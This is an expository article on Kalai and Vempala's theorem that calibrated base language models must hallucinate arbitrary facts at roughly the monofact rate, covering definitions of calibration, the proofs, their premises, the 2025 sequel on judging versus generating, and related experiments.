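# Calibration and hallucination: Kalai and Vempala's argument that calibrated language models must hallucinate

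## What "calibrated" and "hallucinate" mean in this argument

A language model whose probabilities match its training text must sometimes state plausible falsehoods as fact. For facts that follow no rule, such as birthdays, the rate of these "hallucinations" is at least close to the share of facts that occur only once in that text, even if every sentence in it is true.

Adam Kalai, then at Microsoft Research, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech proved this for an idealised setting. Their paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, appeared as a preprint in November 2023 and at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, in Vancouver in June 2024. By September 2025, Kalai had moved to OpenAI, and that month he and Vempala posted a sequel, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI. It extends the theorem to models that receive a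 question and may reply "I don't know", and also argues that most tests reward guessing. *Nature* published a revised version with a new experiment on 22 April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Kalai and Vempala use both "calibrated" and "hallucinate" in a narrow sense. For that reason, they warn against reading the title of their 2023 paper, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", as a proof that hallucination can't be fixed.

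### Predicting text and producing it

Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over texts. It assigns a probability to every possible text, and these probabilities add up to one. In practice, models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. One can therefore use the distribution to predict the next token in an existing text, or to generate a new text by sampling one token at a time.

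A model can be good at predicting text but bad at generating true statements. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence that begins "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday" and gives the glowing reviews as the reason. After "tuna", a phone keyboard could reasonably suggest either "sandwich" or "salad". But if a model makes up the whole sentence from scratch, it is almost certainly false, because there are vastly more combinations of person, dish, place, day and reason than there were lunches.

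In pretraining, the first of two training stages, developers fit the model's probability distribution to a huge collection of text by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability the model gives the text) over the training texts. With natural logarithms, a text given probability one half contributes about 0.7, and a text given probability one in a million contributes about 13.8. The loss measures how well the model predicts the training texts and doesn't check whether sentences the model would invent are true. Giving probability to an invented false sentence raises the loss only by leaving less probability for the training texts.

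Pretraining produces the base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning, in which the developers reward the responses they prefer. One aim of post-training is to reduce hallucination, and one way to do that is to have the model abstain, which means giving a response such as "I don't know" that makes no factual claim. Kalai and Vempala note that base models rarely abstain mid-sentence, because people rarely retract a sentence halfway through writing it by admitting that they have no idea. The theorem concerns base models. In a short talk, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala added that post-training could in principle bring the hallucination rate down to zero.

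### Three things that can be calibrated

Calibration comes from the study of forecasts. In 1982 the statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, explained it with a weather forecaster. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rained on 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain, and if the same match holds at every other percentage. Kalai and Vempala credit Dawid with introducing the notion, but Dawid cites a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler that had already found experienced weather forecasters to be well calibrated on the whole.

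Calibration is an undemanding standard. Suppose it rains in a town on 110 days a year, or about 30 percent of days. A forecaster who announces "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use the forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella. So is a forecaster who announces 100 percent before every wet day and 0 percent before every dry one. Dawid pointed out that calibration does not make a forecast good.

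To say whether a language model is calibrated, we first have to choose which events its probabilities are about, as a weather forecaster's are about rain. The choice matters a great deal here because a model can be calibrated in one sense and not in another.

**Answer calibration** compares confidence with correctness. A model is calibrated at 70 percent confidence if seventy of every hundred answers it gives with that confidence are right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew many replies to the same question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If seven out of ten replies mean Paris, the confidence is 70 percent. Base models that replied in a word or a sentence were well calibrated in this sense, and instruction tuning by reinforcement learning broke the calibration.

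Answer calibration still doesn't measure hallucination, as two extreme cases in the *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues show. A model that attaches 0 percent confidence to every answer has no calibration error if it is always wrong, even though it hallucinates every time. If it is always right, it has the worst possible calibration error but never hallucinates.

**Next-token calibration** compares the probability a model gives a token with how often that token follows. For example, a model is calibrated at all the places in a body of text where it gives "sandwich" a probability of 0.2 if "sandwich" is the next word in a fifth of them. This is nearly the same as answer calibration on a multiple-choice test, where a single letter is the whole answer, but not in free text. A model might begin its reply about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.4), "It's" (0.3) or "The" (0.3),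 and none of these numbers is its confidence that the capital is Paris.

Kalai and Vempala reject next-token calibration because any fact can be worded in many ways, so the probabilities of single words carry little information about the fact. Their evidence is the trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two words before it. A trigram model takes its probabilities from how often each word follows each pair in the training text, so it is calibrated at the token level more or less by construction, yet it produces mostly gibberish. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a trigram model has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". It can use only the words "out of", which are the same in both. If the two sentences are equally common, it gives "her" and "his" a probability of one half each. Those probabilities are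 perfectly calibrated, but the model gets the pronoun wrong half the time.

The theorem uses **generative calibration**, which compares how often a model produces factoids with how often they occur in real text. A factoid is a plausible and arbitrary piece of information that may be true or false, however it is worded. Suppose there are a thousand factoids that a model produces with probability one in ten thousand each. Together they make up a tenth of its output, so if the model is calibrated, they should make up a tenth of what real text contains. Only the average has to match, so some of the thousand may be common in real text and others may never occur in it.

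This comparison does not depend on whether a statement is true. A statement about what Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch may be known to be true and still have a calibrated probability of one in a billion, because that is how often people write it.

### Generative calibration in a world of ten factoids

Suppose we group together all factoids to which a model assigns the same probability. The model has generative calibration if, in every group, the factoids' average frequency in real text equals that probability. Miscalibration is half the sum, over all groups, of the gap between the group's total share of real text and its total share of the model's output. It ranges from 0 to 1.

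Imagine a world with ten factoids, A to J. The first five are true and turn up in real text with the frequencies in the table below. The other five are false and never turn up. Four models might then look like this:

| Factoid | Real text | Exact copy | Uniform | Two-level | Only A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| B (true) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C (true) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
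| D, E (true), each | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| F to J (false), each | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| **Miscalibration** | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Share of output that is false** | | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The exact copy is calibrated. The uniform model puts all ten factoids in one group. Their frequencies in real text add up to 1, so the average is 0.1, which is the probability the model gives each of them. It is therefore calibrated too, although it has learned nothing and half its output is false, like the forecaster who announces the yearly average every morning. The two-level model, which separates the common factoids A and B from the rest but treats the rest alike, is also calibrated. Of the four, only the model that always states A is not calibrated, even though its output is never false.

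The exact copy is calibrated and never wrong, so calibration alone does not make a model produce falsehoods. But nobody can build the exact copy from a limited sample of text. If D does not appear in the sample, nothing distinguishes it from F, and the theorem is about models that cannot tell such statements apart.

Real models seldom give two factoids exactly the same probability, so Kalai and Vempala also sort factoids into bins of neighbouring probabilities, each with roughly the same share of the model's output. The measured miscalibration depends on the number of bins. With a single bin, only the uniform model counts as calibrated, and the exact copy in the table would have a miscalibration of 0.5.

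The sequel by Kalai and colleagues measures miscalibration more simply. It sets one threshold, equal to 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and considers only the statements to which the model assigns a higher probability. Miscalibration is the difference between the share of real text and the share of the model's output that these statements make up. This is like checking a weather forecaster only on days when the forecast probability is above a fixed percentage. In the ten-factoid world, the threshold is 0.2 and all four models get the same scores as before, but in general this test is easier to pass. It is also much easier to carry out, because an auditor needs only a sample of real text and a sample of the model's output. The 2023 version may be impossible to compute for a real model because each fact can be worded in so many ways.

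### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination, in these papers, is a plausible falsehood that a language model states as fact. The word "plausible" excludes nonsense, which is why trigram models could often be wrong but rarely hallucinate. The *Nature* paper opens with a typical case, in which Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy", all wrong. In the formal model of 2023, a hallucination is simply any factoid that is not a fact.

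Some researchers define hallucination differently, as output that has no basis in the training data. Kalai and colleagues point out that this difference disappears for the theorem, because they assume the training data contains no errors, and a false statement cannot be based on true ones. The same assumption excludes two familiar sources of falsehood, mistakes that a model copies from its training text and facts that have gone out of date.

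Several neighbouring kinds of error fall outside the argument of 2023:

- **Errors against a supplied document.** A model that summarises or translates a text may add things that are not in it. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why this must happen, because if one can check the output against the source, one can filter the mistakes out.
- **Errors of arithmetic and reasoning.** A wrong sum is false and may look plausible, but a rule settles the matter, and Kalai and Vempala leave such errors out. The sequel casts its net wider. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and got "2" or "3" in ten trials out of ten. They count this as a hallucination, though one that comes from a poor model. A reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out and found the single D.
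- **Lying.** Kalai and Vempala use the word for a statement that disagrees with the model's own training data, with no intention implied. A model that repeats a mistake from its training data is wrong without lying. In their ideal world, where the data hold only facts, every falsehood is also a lie in this thin sense, so the bound covers both.

That leaves falsehoods about arbitrary facts. A fact is systematic if some rule lets you infer it from other facts, and arbitrary if no rule does. The fact that 17 is less than 252,395 is systematic. Perhaps nobody had ever written it down, but anyone who knows how numbers work can infer it. By contrast, a book title that nobody has ever written down is a fabrication. Kalai and colleagues formalize the idea of an arbitrary fact by choosing the correct answer to each question at random, with every possible answer equally likely and each question independent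 of the others. Knowing a million people's birthdays then doesn't help you predict the next person's, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

Kalai and Vempala exclude people who eat the same lunch at the same place every day from their example, because those lunches are systematic. They also concede that facts overlap. For example, Alexa Wilkins's Tuesday sandwich implies that she has been to Salumeria at least once. They acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for facts with even a mild pattern.

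A fact is arbitrary if no rule yields it, even if it is well known. Einstein's birthday is arbitrary, but models seldom get it wrong because the training text repeats it many times. The birthday of someone mentioned there only in an obituary is equally arbitrary, but it appears only once.

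## The 2023 theorem and its premises

Kalai and Vempala derive a minimum for the hallucination rate, which is the probability that a text the model generates contains a false factoid. After training on n documents, their simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n. The other three terms weaken the bound. Miscalibration is the measured distance from generative calibration. The ratio of facts to falsehoods is tiny wherever falsehoods far outnumber facts. The 7/√n term allows for an unlucky sample.

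Suppose a model trains on a million documents, and 200,000 of them each state a fact that appears nowhere else in the data. The monofact rate is then 0.20. If miscalibration is 0.02 and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the minimum hallucination rate is 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.173, so more than a sixth of what the model generates is false. If the monofact rate were 0.02 instead, this minimum would be negative, and the theorem would not rule out a hallucination rate of zero.

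### Why facts that appear once matter

The proof centers on the missing mass, the probability that the next fact drawn from the source never appeared in the training data. Nobody can observe it directly, because it depends on facts absent from the data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it, and the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 in a paper on the frequencies of species.

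A collector catches 100 butterflies, including 20 species caught only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 20/100, the number of species caught once divided by the total number of butterflies.

This works because the fact in each of the n training documents appears exactly once in the data if none of the other n − 1 documents contains it. On average, the probability of that is the missing mass after n − 1 documents, so the expected monofact rate after n documents equals the expected missing mass after n − 1. One more document lowers the expected missing mass by at most 1/n, so the expected monofact rate and the expected missing mass after n documents differ by at most 1/n. Chance adds a further gap in any particular sample, but for a million documents the total gap is at most about 0.007 with 99 percent probability. This is true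 however many facts there are and however unevenly people mention them.

Kalai and Vempala argue that even a corpus covering much of the web can contain many facts that appear only once, because developers work to remove duplicates and public meeting notes are full of unremarkable details that nobody repeats. They add that under power laws, where a few items are very common and many are rare, a constant fraction of items often appears exactly once however large the data set grows. This last point is weaker than it looks because the constant fraction is a share of distinct items, whereas the monofact rate divides by the number of documents and can still fall as the data grow.

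### The proof in five steps

In Kalai and Vempala's setup, chance determines which factoids are true and how often people write each one. The training documents then come independently from the resulting distribution, and a learning algorithm turns them into a model. For example, the facts could be chosen and ranked at random, with the second most common fact half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Facts can therefore differ enormously in frequency, as long as there is no way to tell in advance which factoids are facts.

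A factoid is "seen" if it occurs in the training data and "unseen" if it doesn't. The theorem assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods, so all falsehoods are unseen.

1. Calibration makes the model put probability on unseen factoids. A calibrated model gives each factoid the average real-text frequency of its group. The total probability it gives to unseen factoids is therefore the total of these averages, and a miscalibrated model can fall short of that total by at most its miscalibration.
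2. Averaging within groups barely lowers the total. If a group holds one seen fact and a million unseen factoids, only about a millionth of the group's probability goes to the seen fact. In general, the expected loss is at most the number of seen factoids divided by the number of unseen ones. The unseen factoids therefore keep roughly the whole missing mass.
3. The learning algorithm has no means of telling true unseen factoids from false ones. By assumption, each has the same probability of being true given the training data. In the worked example that probability is at most one in a million.
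4. Almost all of the probability on unseen factoids therefore falls on falsehoods, whichever of them the model favours.
5. The Good-Turing estimate replaces the unknown missing mass with the monofact rate, which anyone with the training data can in principle count.

The constant 300 comes from converting a bound on an average into one that holds with 99 percent probability. Averaging and lucky guesses each weaken the bound by at most the ratio of facts to falsehoods in expectation, so together they weaken it by at most twice that ratio. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 150 times its average with a probability of at most 1/150, so the combined loss exceeds 300 times the ratio with at most that probability. This accounts for two-thirds of the permitted 1 percent chance of failure, and the Good-Turing estimate accounts for the rest.

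The proof uses calibration only in the first two steps. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that under the same assumptions about unseen factoids, any model that gives these factoids some probability almost certainly gives some to falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. If the model spreads its probability widely, most of it goes to falsehoods because nearly everything unseen is false. If the model concentrates on a single unseen factoid, that factoid is almost certainly false too. Calibration matters because it rules out the one safe policy, which is to give probability only to facts in the training data.

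### Models that never err

The exact copy of real text does not refute the theorem, because the theorem is about learning algorithms. It holds for every algorithm, with 99 percent probability over the random choice of world and training data. An algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs the same distribution is exactly right in the one world that happens to match, but badly wrong in nearly all the others. To produce the exact copy reliably, an algorithm would need to see nearly every fact, which would leave the missing mass close to zero.

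A model that only repeats its training facts also never errs, and it is easy to build from finite data. It assigns zero probability to the facts it has not seen, whose share of real text equals the missing mass. Its miscalibration is therefore at least the missing mass, about 0.20 in the worked example, so the bound is zero or below.

A language model can have low cross-entropy loss and still rarely hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala imagine modifying a model so that it outputs the word "yay" 99 times out of 100 and otherwise generates text as before. The modified model hallucinates less than 1 percent of the time, yet its loss rises by at most the logarithm of 100, or about 4.6 per document, a small increase for a long document. It is badly miscalibrated because it produces far fewer factoids than real text contains. This is one reason they base the theorem on calibration rather than loss.

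They also show that nobody can raise the minimum much above the monofact rate in general. They prove this by constructing an algorithm that memorises the training facts and computes the monofact rate. It then divides that much probability equally among all unseen factoids and the rest equally among the seen ones. In the worked example, the model repeats a random training fact 80 percent of the time and states a random unseen factoid 20 percent of the time, so it errs at most 20 percent of the time. With 99 percent probability, its miscalibration is at most about 0.007. The construction works in every world, but it produces a poor language model, because the model would mention Einstein's birthday no more often than one from an obscure obituary.

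### Clean data, single facts and no prompts

The theorem assumes error-free documents from an unchanging source, at most one factoid in each, and a model that generates text without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala argue that a minimum hallucination rate is more telling if it holds even under ideal conditions. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo apply this argument to errors in the data in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026), the notes of a lecture at MIT. Such errors should only add hallucinations, and a proof that leaves them out shows that they are not the sole cause.

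That reply works well for errors, but less well for the assumption that documents are independent. Websites copy one another, and developers then delete many of the copies, so a fact that a hundred sites copied word for word may remain in only one document. It then counts as a monofact even though it was common, and the monofact rate overstates the missing mass.

Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one factoid. They introduce this limit as a convenience that further notation could remove. But in their conclusion, they concede that several facts in one document might make models less likely to hallucinate, in which case the bound would not apply.

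Prompts can raise or lower the hallucination rate. If the prompt already contains the relevant facts, the model can complete it without inventing any. But a prompt such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" has no true completion. The 2025 sequel assumes that prompts come from the same distribution in training and in use.

### Sparsity and regularity

Sparsity means that falsehoods far outnumber facts, which is easy to accept for claims about what people ate for lunch and for references. Kalai and Vempala suggest leaving out trivial variants, such as references that differ only in an author's middle name, because a reference with a wrong middle name is neither clearly true nor clearly false.

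The bound is weaker for birthdays. For a fixed list of people, there are only 364 falsehoods per fact, so the sparsity term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is informative only if the monofact rate exceeds that. At 90 percent certainty the term falls to 0.08. In the sequel, Kalai and colleagues reduce the corresponding term for birthdays to 2/364, or about 0.005.

The theorem depends most heavily on its regularity premise. In its strict form, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Kalai and Vempala also allow a looser form, in which no unseen factoid exceeds the average by more than a factor of r, but this multiplies the sparsity term by r. In the worked example, an r of 100 raises the term from 0.0003 to 0.03, which weakens the bound only slightly, but an r of 1,000 raises it to 0.3 and makes the bound vacuous.

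The looser form allows some dependence between facts. If each person eats one lunch a day, learning what somebody ate on Tuesday rules out every other lunch for that person on that day and makes the remaining factoids slightly more likely than average. But Kalai and Vempala accept that r becomes prohibitively large if many people are "predictable eaters", and that a model might then hallucinate less because it can learn their habits.

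Without the assumption of equal expected frequencies, the proof multiplies the sparsity term by n, which turns 0.0003 into 300 in the worked example. Das and Srivastava remove the dependence on n without that assumption, so a larger corpus alone does not make the minimum hallucination rate vanish. However, their bound is weak because it divides the missing mass by the maximum number of facts plus one. With a million facts and a missing mass of 0.20, it guarantees a rate of only about two in ten million.

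Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to the regularity assumption. They argue that if true unseen statements look exactly like false ones, a model can practically never state a truth that its training data lack, and so it can't make discoveries. They replace the assumption with a "frontier" of candidates that the data make plausible but don't settle. If each candidate has a 10 to 50 percent chance of being true, the model should produce between one and nine falsehoods for every truth on the frontier. In their tests on materials and DNA sequences, models recovered results that postdated their training.

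This changes the bound in such fields. Suppose a calibrated model puts 0.20 of its output on unseen statements, all on a frontier where half the candidates are true. Its hallucination rate is then about 0.10, half the monofact rate. A stranger's birthday has no such frontier, so the original argument still applies.

### Are real base models calibrated?

Even where facts are sparse and regular, the theorem applies to a real base model only if the model's miscalibration is smaller than the monofact rate. This is hard to check because each fact can be worded in many ways and the factoids' true frequencies are unknown. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, use a substitute measure that requires only the training sample, and test it in settings where they control the frequencies.

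The evidence that real models are calibrated is indirect. OpenAI found GPT-4 well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning, but Kalai and Vempala point out that this is not generative calibration. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues argue from the training objective. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all statements above a certain probability threshold by a common factor, and rescale so that all probabilities add up to one. If the model had given these statements too much or too little total probability, some factor would lower the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss is therefore calibrated at that threshold, provided its architecture can represent such a simple adjustment.

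This supports only the simpler, single-threshold measure of calibration in the sequel. It also concerns the loss on all the text the source could produce, whereas developers minimise the loss on a finite sample. A model that reproduces the training documents with their exact frequencies achieves the lowest possible loss on that sample. It never hallucinates, but it is miscalibrated by at least the missing mass. Base models approach generative calibration only to the extent that they learn to predict new text instead of memorising the training documents.

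### Invented references

References to nonexistent books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, and lawyers have paid a $5,000 fine for submitting research that contained invented court cases. The theorem does not predict invented book and article references. Authors and institutions want publicity, so even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on a CV, an institutional page and several indexes. The monofact rate for references should therefore be low, except for work published in the last day or so.

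Kalai and Vempala can make this distinction because their bound applies separately to each kind of fact, with slightly larger error terms. If half of all posts about lunches state something that appears only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of its lunches. For references, the minimum hallucination rate may be close to zero. If the minimum is zero, a model can still hallucinate references, but the errors must have another cause.

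In 2023, Kalai and Vempala suggested that language models may invent references because their capacity is limited. A model may have many more parameters than there are articles, but these parameters must also store everything else the model has learned. The *Nature* paper similarly suggests that a neural network may represent references poorly and is less reliable than a database of titles. If so, looking references up should help even if the database contains only the training data, because that data includes references the model stored poorly.

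The theorem alone can't show why a model made a particular mistake. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's 2001 dissertation, and all three gave wrong titles. Models seldom get the title of Einstein's dissertation wrong. This difference fits the monofact account if Kalai's title appeared only once in the training data, but it would also arise if models need many repetitions to store a title reliably.

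## Whether a model can be both calibrated and factual

The 2025 sequel covers errors of every kind, whether they come from a fact that appears only once or from a model that stores facts badly. It compares two tasks, generating a text and judging whether a given text is valid. Kalai, Vempala and their colleagues prove that a calibrated base model that is bad at judging must also make errors when it generates.

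### From judging to generating

Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. As in 2023, real text contains no errors. The judge sees a piece of real text half the time and an error picked at random from E the other half, and has to say which it is. Kalai and colleagues call this the "Is-It-Valid" problem. For any base model, they prove that

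generation error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − |V|/|E| − miscalibration

The model itself serves as a classifier that accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Miscalibration is the difference between the share of real text that is accepted and the share of the model's output that is accepted.

The *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues gives a short proof, which treats the judge's two possible mistakes separately:

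- **Accepting an error.** Each error turns up in the judge's test with probability 1/(2|E|). The judge accepts it only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as high. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the judging error rate.
- **Rejecting a valid text.** Suppose the rejected texts make up a share b of real text. Real text is half of the test, so these mistakes add b/2 to the judging error rate. The same texts make up at least b − miscalibration of the model's output. No more than |V|/|E| of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and the model gives each rejected one a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least b − miscalibration − |V|/|E|, consists of errors.

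Adding the two cases gives the bound. The proof doesn't depend on why the judge fails. The facts may be arbitrary, or the model may be unsuited to the task, as when a model that reads text as tokens has to count letters.

The bound is useful only if miscalibration is small. The earlier argument that pretraining makes it small relies on the derivative of the loss as the probabilities of all texts above the threshold are rescaled. Let a be these texts' share of real text and m their share of the model's output. Multiplying their probabilities by s, and then rescaling so that everything adds up to one, changes the cross-entropy loss by −a log s + log(1 − m + ms). The slope of this expression at s = 1 is m − a, whose size is the miscalibration. Unless the slope is zero, some small change in s lowers the loss.

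The gain can be tiny, however. If a is 0.7 and m is 0.8, the best s is about 0.58, which lowers the loss by 0.03 per text. A real training run could easily leave some miscalibration of this size in place.

### Prompts, abstentions and birthdays

The bound also holds for models that respond to prompts. The term |V|/|E| then becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt. For arbitrary facts, every prompt has two valid responses: the correct answer and "I don't know".

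If the answer to a question never appears in the training data, the judge can do no better than chance. The data contain no information about the correct birthday, so it might as well be drawn at random after training. Suppose the judge accepts 10 percent of all dates for a certain person. It then has a 90 percent chance of rejecting the correct date, and on average it accepts 10 percent of the wrong ones. Correct and wrong dates each make up half of the test, so the judge errs half the time. The error rate is the same whatever share of the dates it accepts.

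Doubling this error rate gives 100 percent. The generation error rate is therefore at least roughly the missing mass, here the probability that real text answers a question that the training data leave unanswered. Kalai and colleagues estimate it by the singleton rate, which is the number of prompts answered exactly once in training, ignoring "I don't know", divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

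hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(fewest wrong answers to any prompt) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

Suppose the training data consist of 100 million birthday questions with their responses, and 20 million of these questions are answered only once, so the singleton rate is 0.20. There are 364 wrong dates per person, so the second term is about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. The hallucination rate is therefore at least 0.18 minus miscalibration. The 2023 bound is uninformative here because its corresponding term is 0.82.

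The newer bound needs more data, though. Its third term is 0.12 with a million examples, but with 100,000 it is 0.33, which is larger than the singleton rate.

Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text may not prevent hallucination. A model can match that text by learning how often people decline to answer a question, without learning to decline when it lacks the answer itself. If a third of the responses about somebody's birthday are "I don't know", such a model abstains a third of the time and makes up a date the rest of the time.

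### Guessing and abstaining with the same probabilities

Kalai and colleagues show that the new bound is nearly tight by constructing a calibrated model whose error rate barely exceeds it. The model memorises every answer in its training data. If a person's birthday isn't in that data, the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates.

Suppose real text always gives an answer, and a fifth of all prompts ask for birthdays that aren't in the training data. The model could respond to these prompts by sampling a date. Or it could answer only if its confidence is above 50 percent, and otherwise say "I don't know".

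| | Samples a date | Abstains below 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate over all prompts | 0.1995 | 0 |
| Miscalibration in the generative sense | 0 | 0.20 |
| Confidence in any one date for an unknown person | 1/365 | 1/365 |
| Chance that this date is correct | 1/365 | 1/365 |

The model has the same knowledge and confidence in both columns. When it samples, it gives the wrong date for 364 out of 365 unknown people. When it abstains, it makes no errors, but its output no longer matches real text, which gives dates for these people. Factuality therefore conflicts with generative calibration but not with answer calibration.

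The two senses of calibration also reconcile two statements by Kalai and colleagues that seem contradictory. In *Nature*, they write that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". By this they mean that the models should not match real text, not that they should be overconfident. In a September 2025 post on OpenAI's website, they discuss answer calibration, which they treat as desirable and as requiring much less computation than accuracy. In their example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply say so, whereas a model with a little knowledge of it has to work out how confident it should be. The model in the right-hand column satisfies both statements.

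Birthdays are an easy case because the model is either nearly certain of the date or has little basis for a guess. But if a model is 70 percent confident in each of a hundred answers and its confidence is accurate, about thirty are wrong. A confidence threshold of 50 percent keeps all the wrong answers, and a threshold of 90 percent removes the correct ones too.

Answer calibration alone isn't enough to determine when a model should abstain. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, which is whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that gets 60 percent of questions right and always reports 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers.

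### Why only base models must hallucinate

Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample to a broader claim, they describe a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it responds "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, so their bound implies that it must be badly miscalibrated if it faces the same prompts as a base model. This miscalibration is harmless because an assistant doesn't need to reproduce the frequencies of real text. Only pretraining pushes a model to do that, and post-training can use a different objective.

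Calling hallucination "inevitable" is slightly too strong even for base models, because one that only recites its training documents doesn't hallucinate. A program that answers only from a database doesn't hallucinate either, but it can answer very few questions. It shows that hallucination isn't logically necessary, but not how much a model can answer without hallucinating.

Other impossibility results concern different problems. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study an algorithm that sees more and more strings from an unknown language and must produce new ones. They prove that it can eventually produce only valid strings, but their method may leave out much of the language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) prove that for many collections of languages, no algorithm can achieve both validity and full breadth. This trade-off doesn't involve calibration or the number of times a fact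 appears. Xu and colleagues (2024) argue from computability that every computable model errs on some question-answering task. Their argument requires the model to match the correct answer every time, so it doesn't rule out a model that avoids false statements by abstaining.

### Making models miscalibrated on purpose

If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, making it less calibrated might reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns tested this in an experiment published in *PNAS* in February 2026. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They set the monofact rate by changing how unevenly they repeated the records. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent.

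The hallucination rate rose only half as steeply as expected from the monofact rate alone, but this does not contradict the theorem, because miscalibration rose too. Miao and Kearns then held the monofact rate fixed and gave extra weight to about 6 percent of the training records. This raised miscalibration and in some cases halved the hallucination rate.

They also fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. For T5-Small, with a monofact rate of about 28 percent, they repeated 5 percent of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. Hallucination in freely generated text fell by roughly 40 percent. The model's accuracy at completing prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving slowly with ordinary training.

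Repeating examples at the end of training reduced hallucination in the two T5 models but increased it in the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots. In GPT-2, repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination by 8 to 10 percent. Miscalibration therefore lowers the theoretical minimum rate of hallucination, but whether the actual rate falls depends on which outputs gain probability. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

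These results support the theorem's general picture, although Miao and Kearns didn't try to verify the exact inequality. Their paper also mixes up the two senses of calibration. It introduces calibration as the match between a model's ratings and the share of statements that are true, which is answer calibration, but its formula measures generative calibration. The journal lists Kalai and Vempala as the paper's reviewers.

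### What post-training does to confidence

The best-known evidence that post-training affects calibration is OpenAI's 2023 measurement of GPT-4. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to the options A, B, C and D closely matched how often they were correct, but the match was worse afterwards. A possible reason, mentioned in *Agentic Large Language Models*, is that the reward models used in such training tend to favour confident responses.

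Kalai and colleagues reprint the GPT-4 charts as evidence that base models are calibrated, but the charts come from a multiple-choice test, which doesn't measure generative calibration. The theorem's bound would also be weak on such a test, because with only three wrong options per question, the ratio of valid to erroneous responses would be at least a third.

Newer measurements by Nakkiran and colleagues cover open-ended questions and models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They found that instruction tuning breaks answer calibration, and that base models also lose it when they reason step by step before answering. Their explanation resembles the derivative above. If a model is right on only 60 percent of the questions where it is 70 percent confident, it could lower its loss by reducing the probability of its most likely answer. But to do so, it must be able to predict, before it writes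 the first word, how likely it is to end up at that answer, and it often can't until it has worked through the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds these adjustments, with only partial theoretical support.

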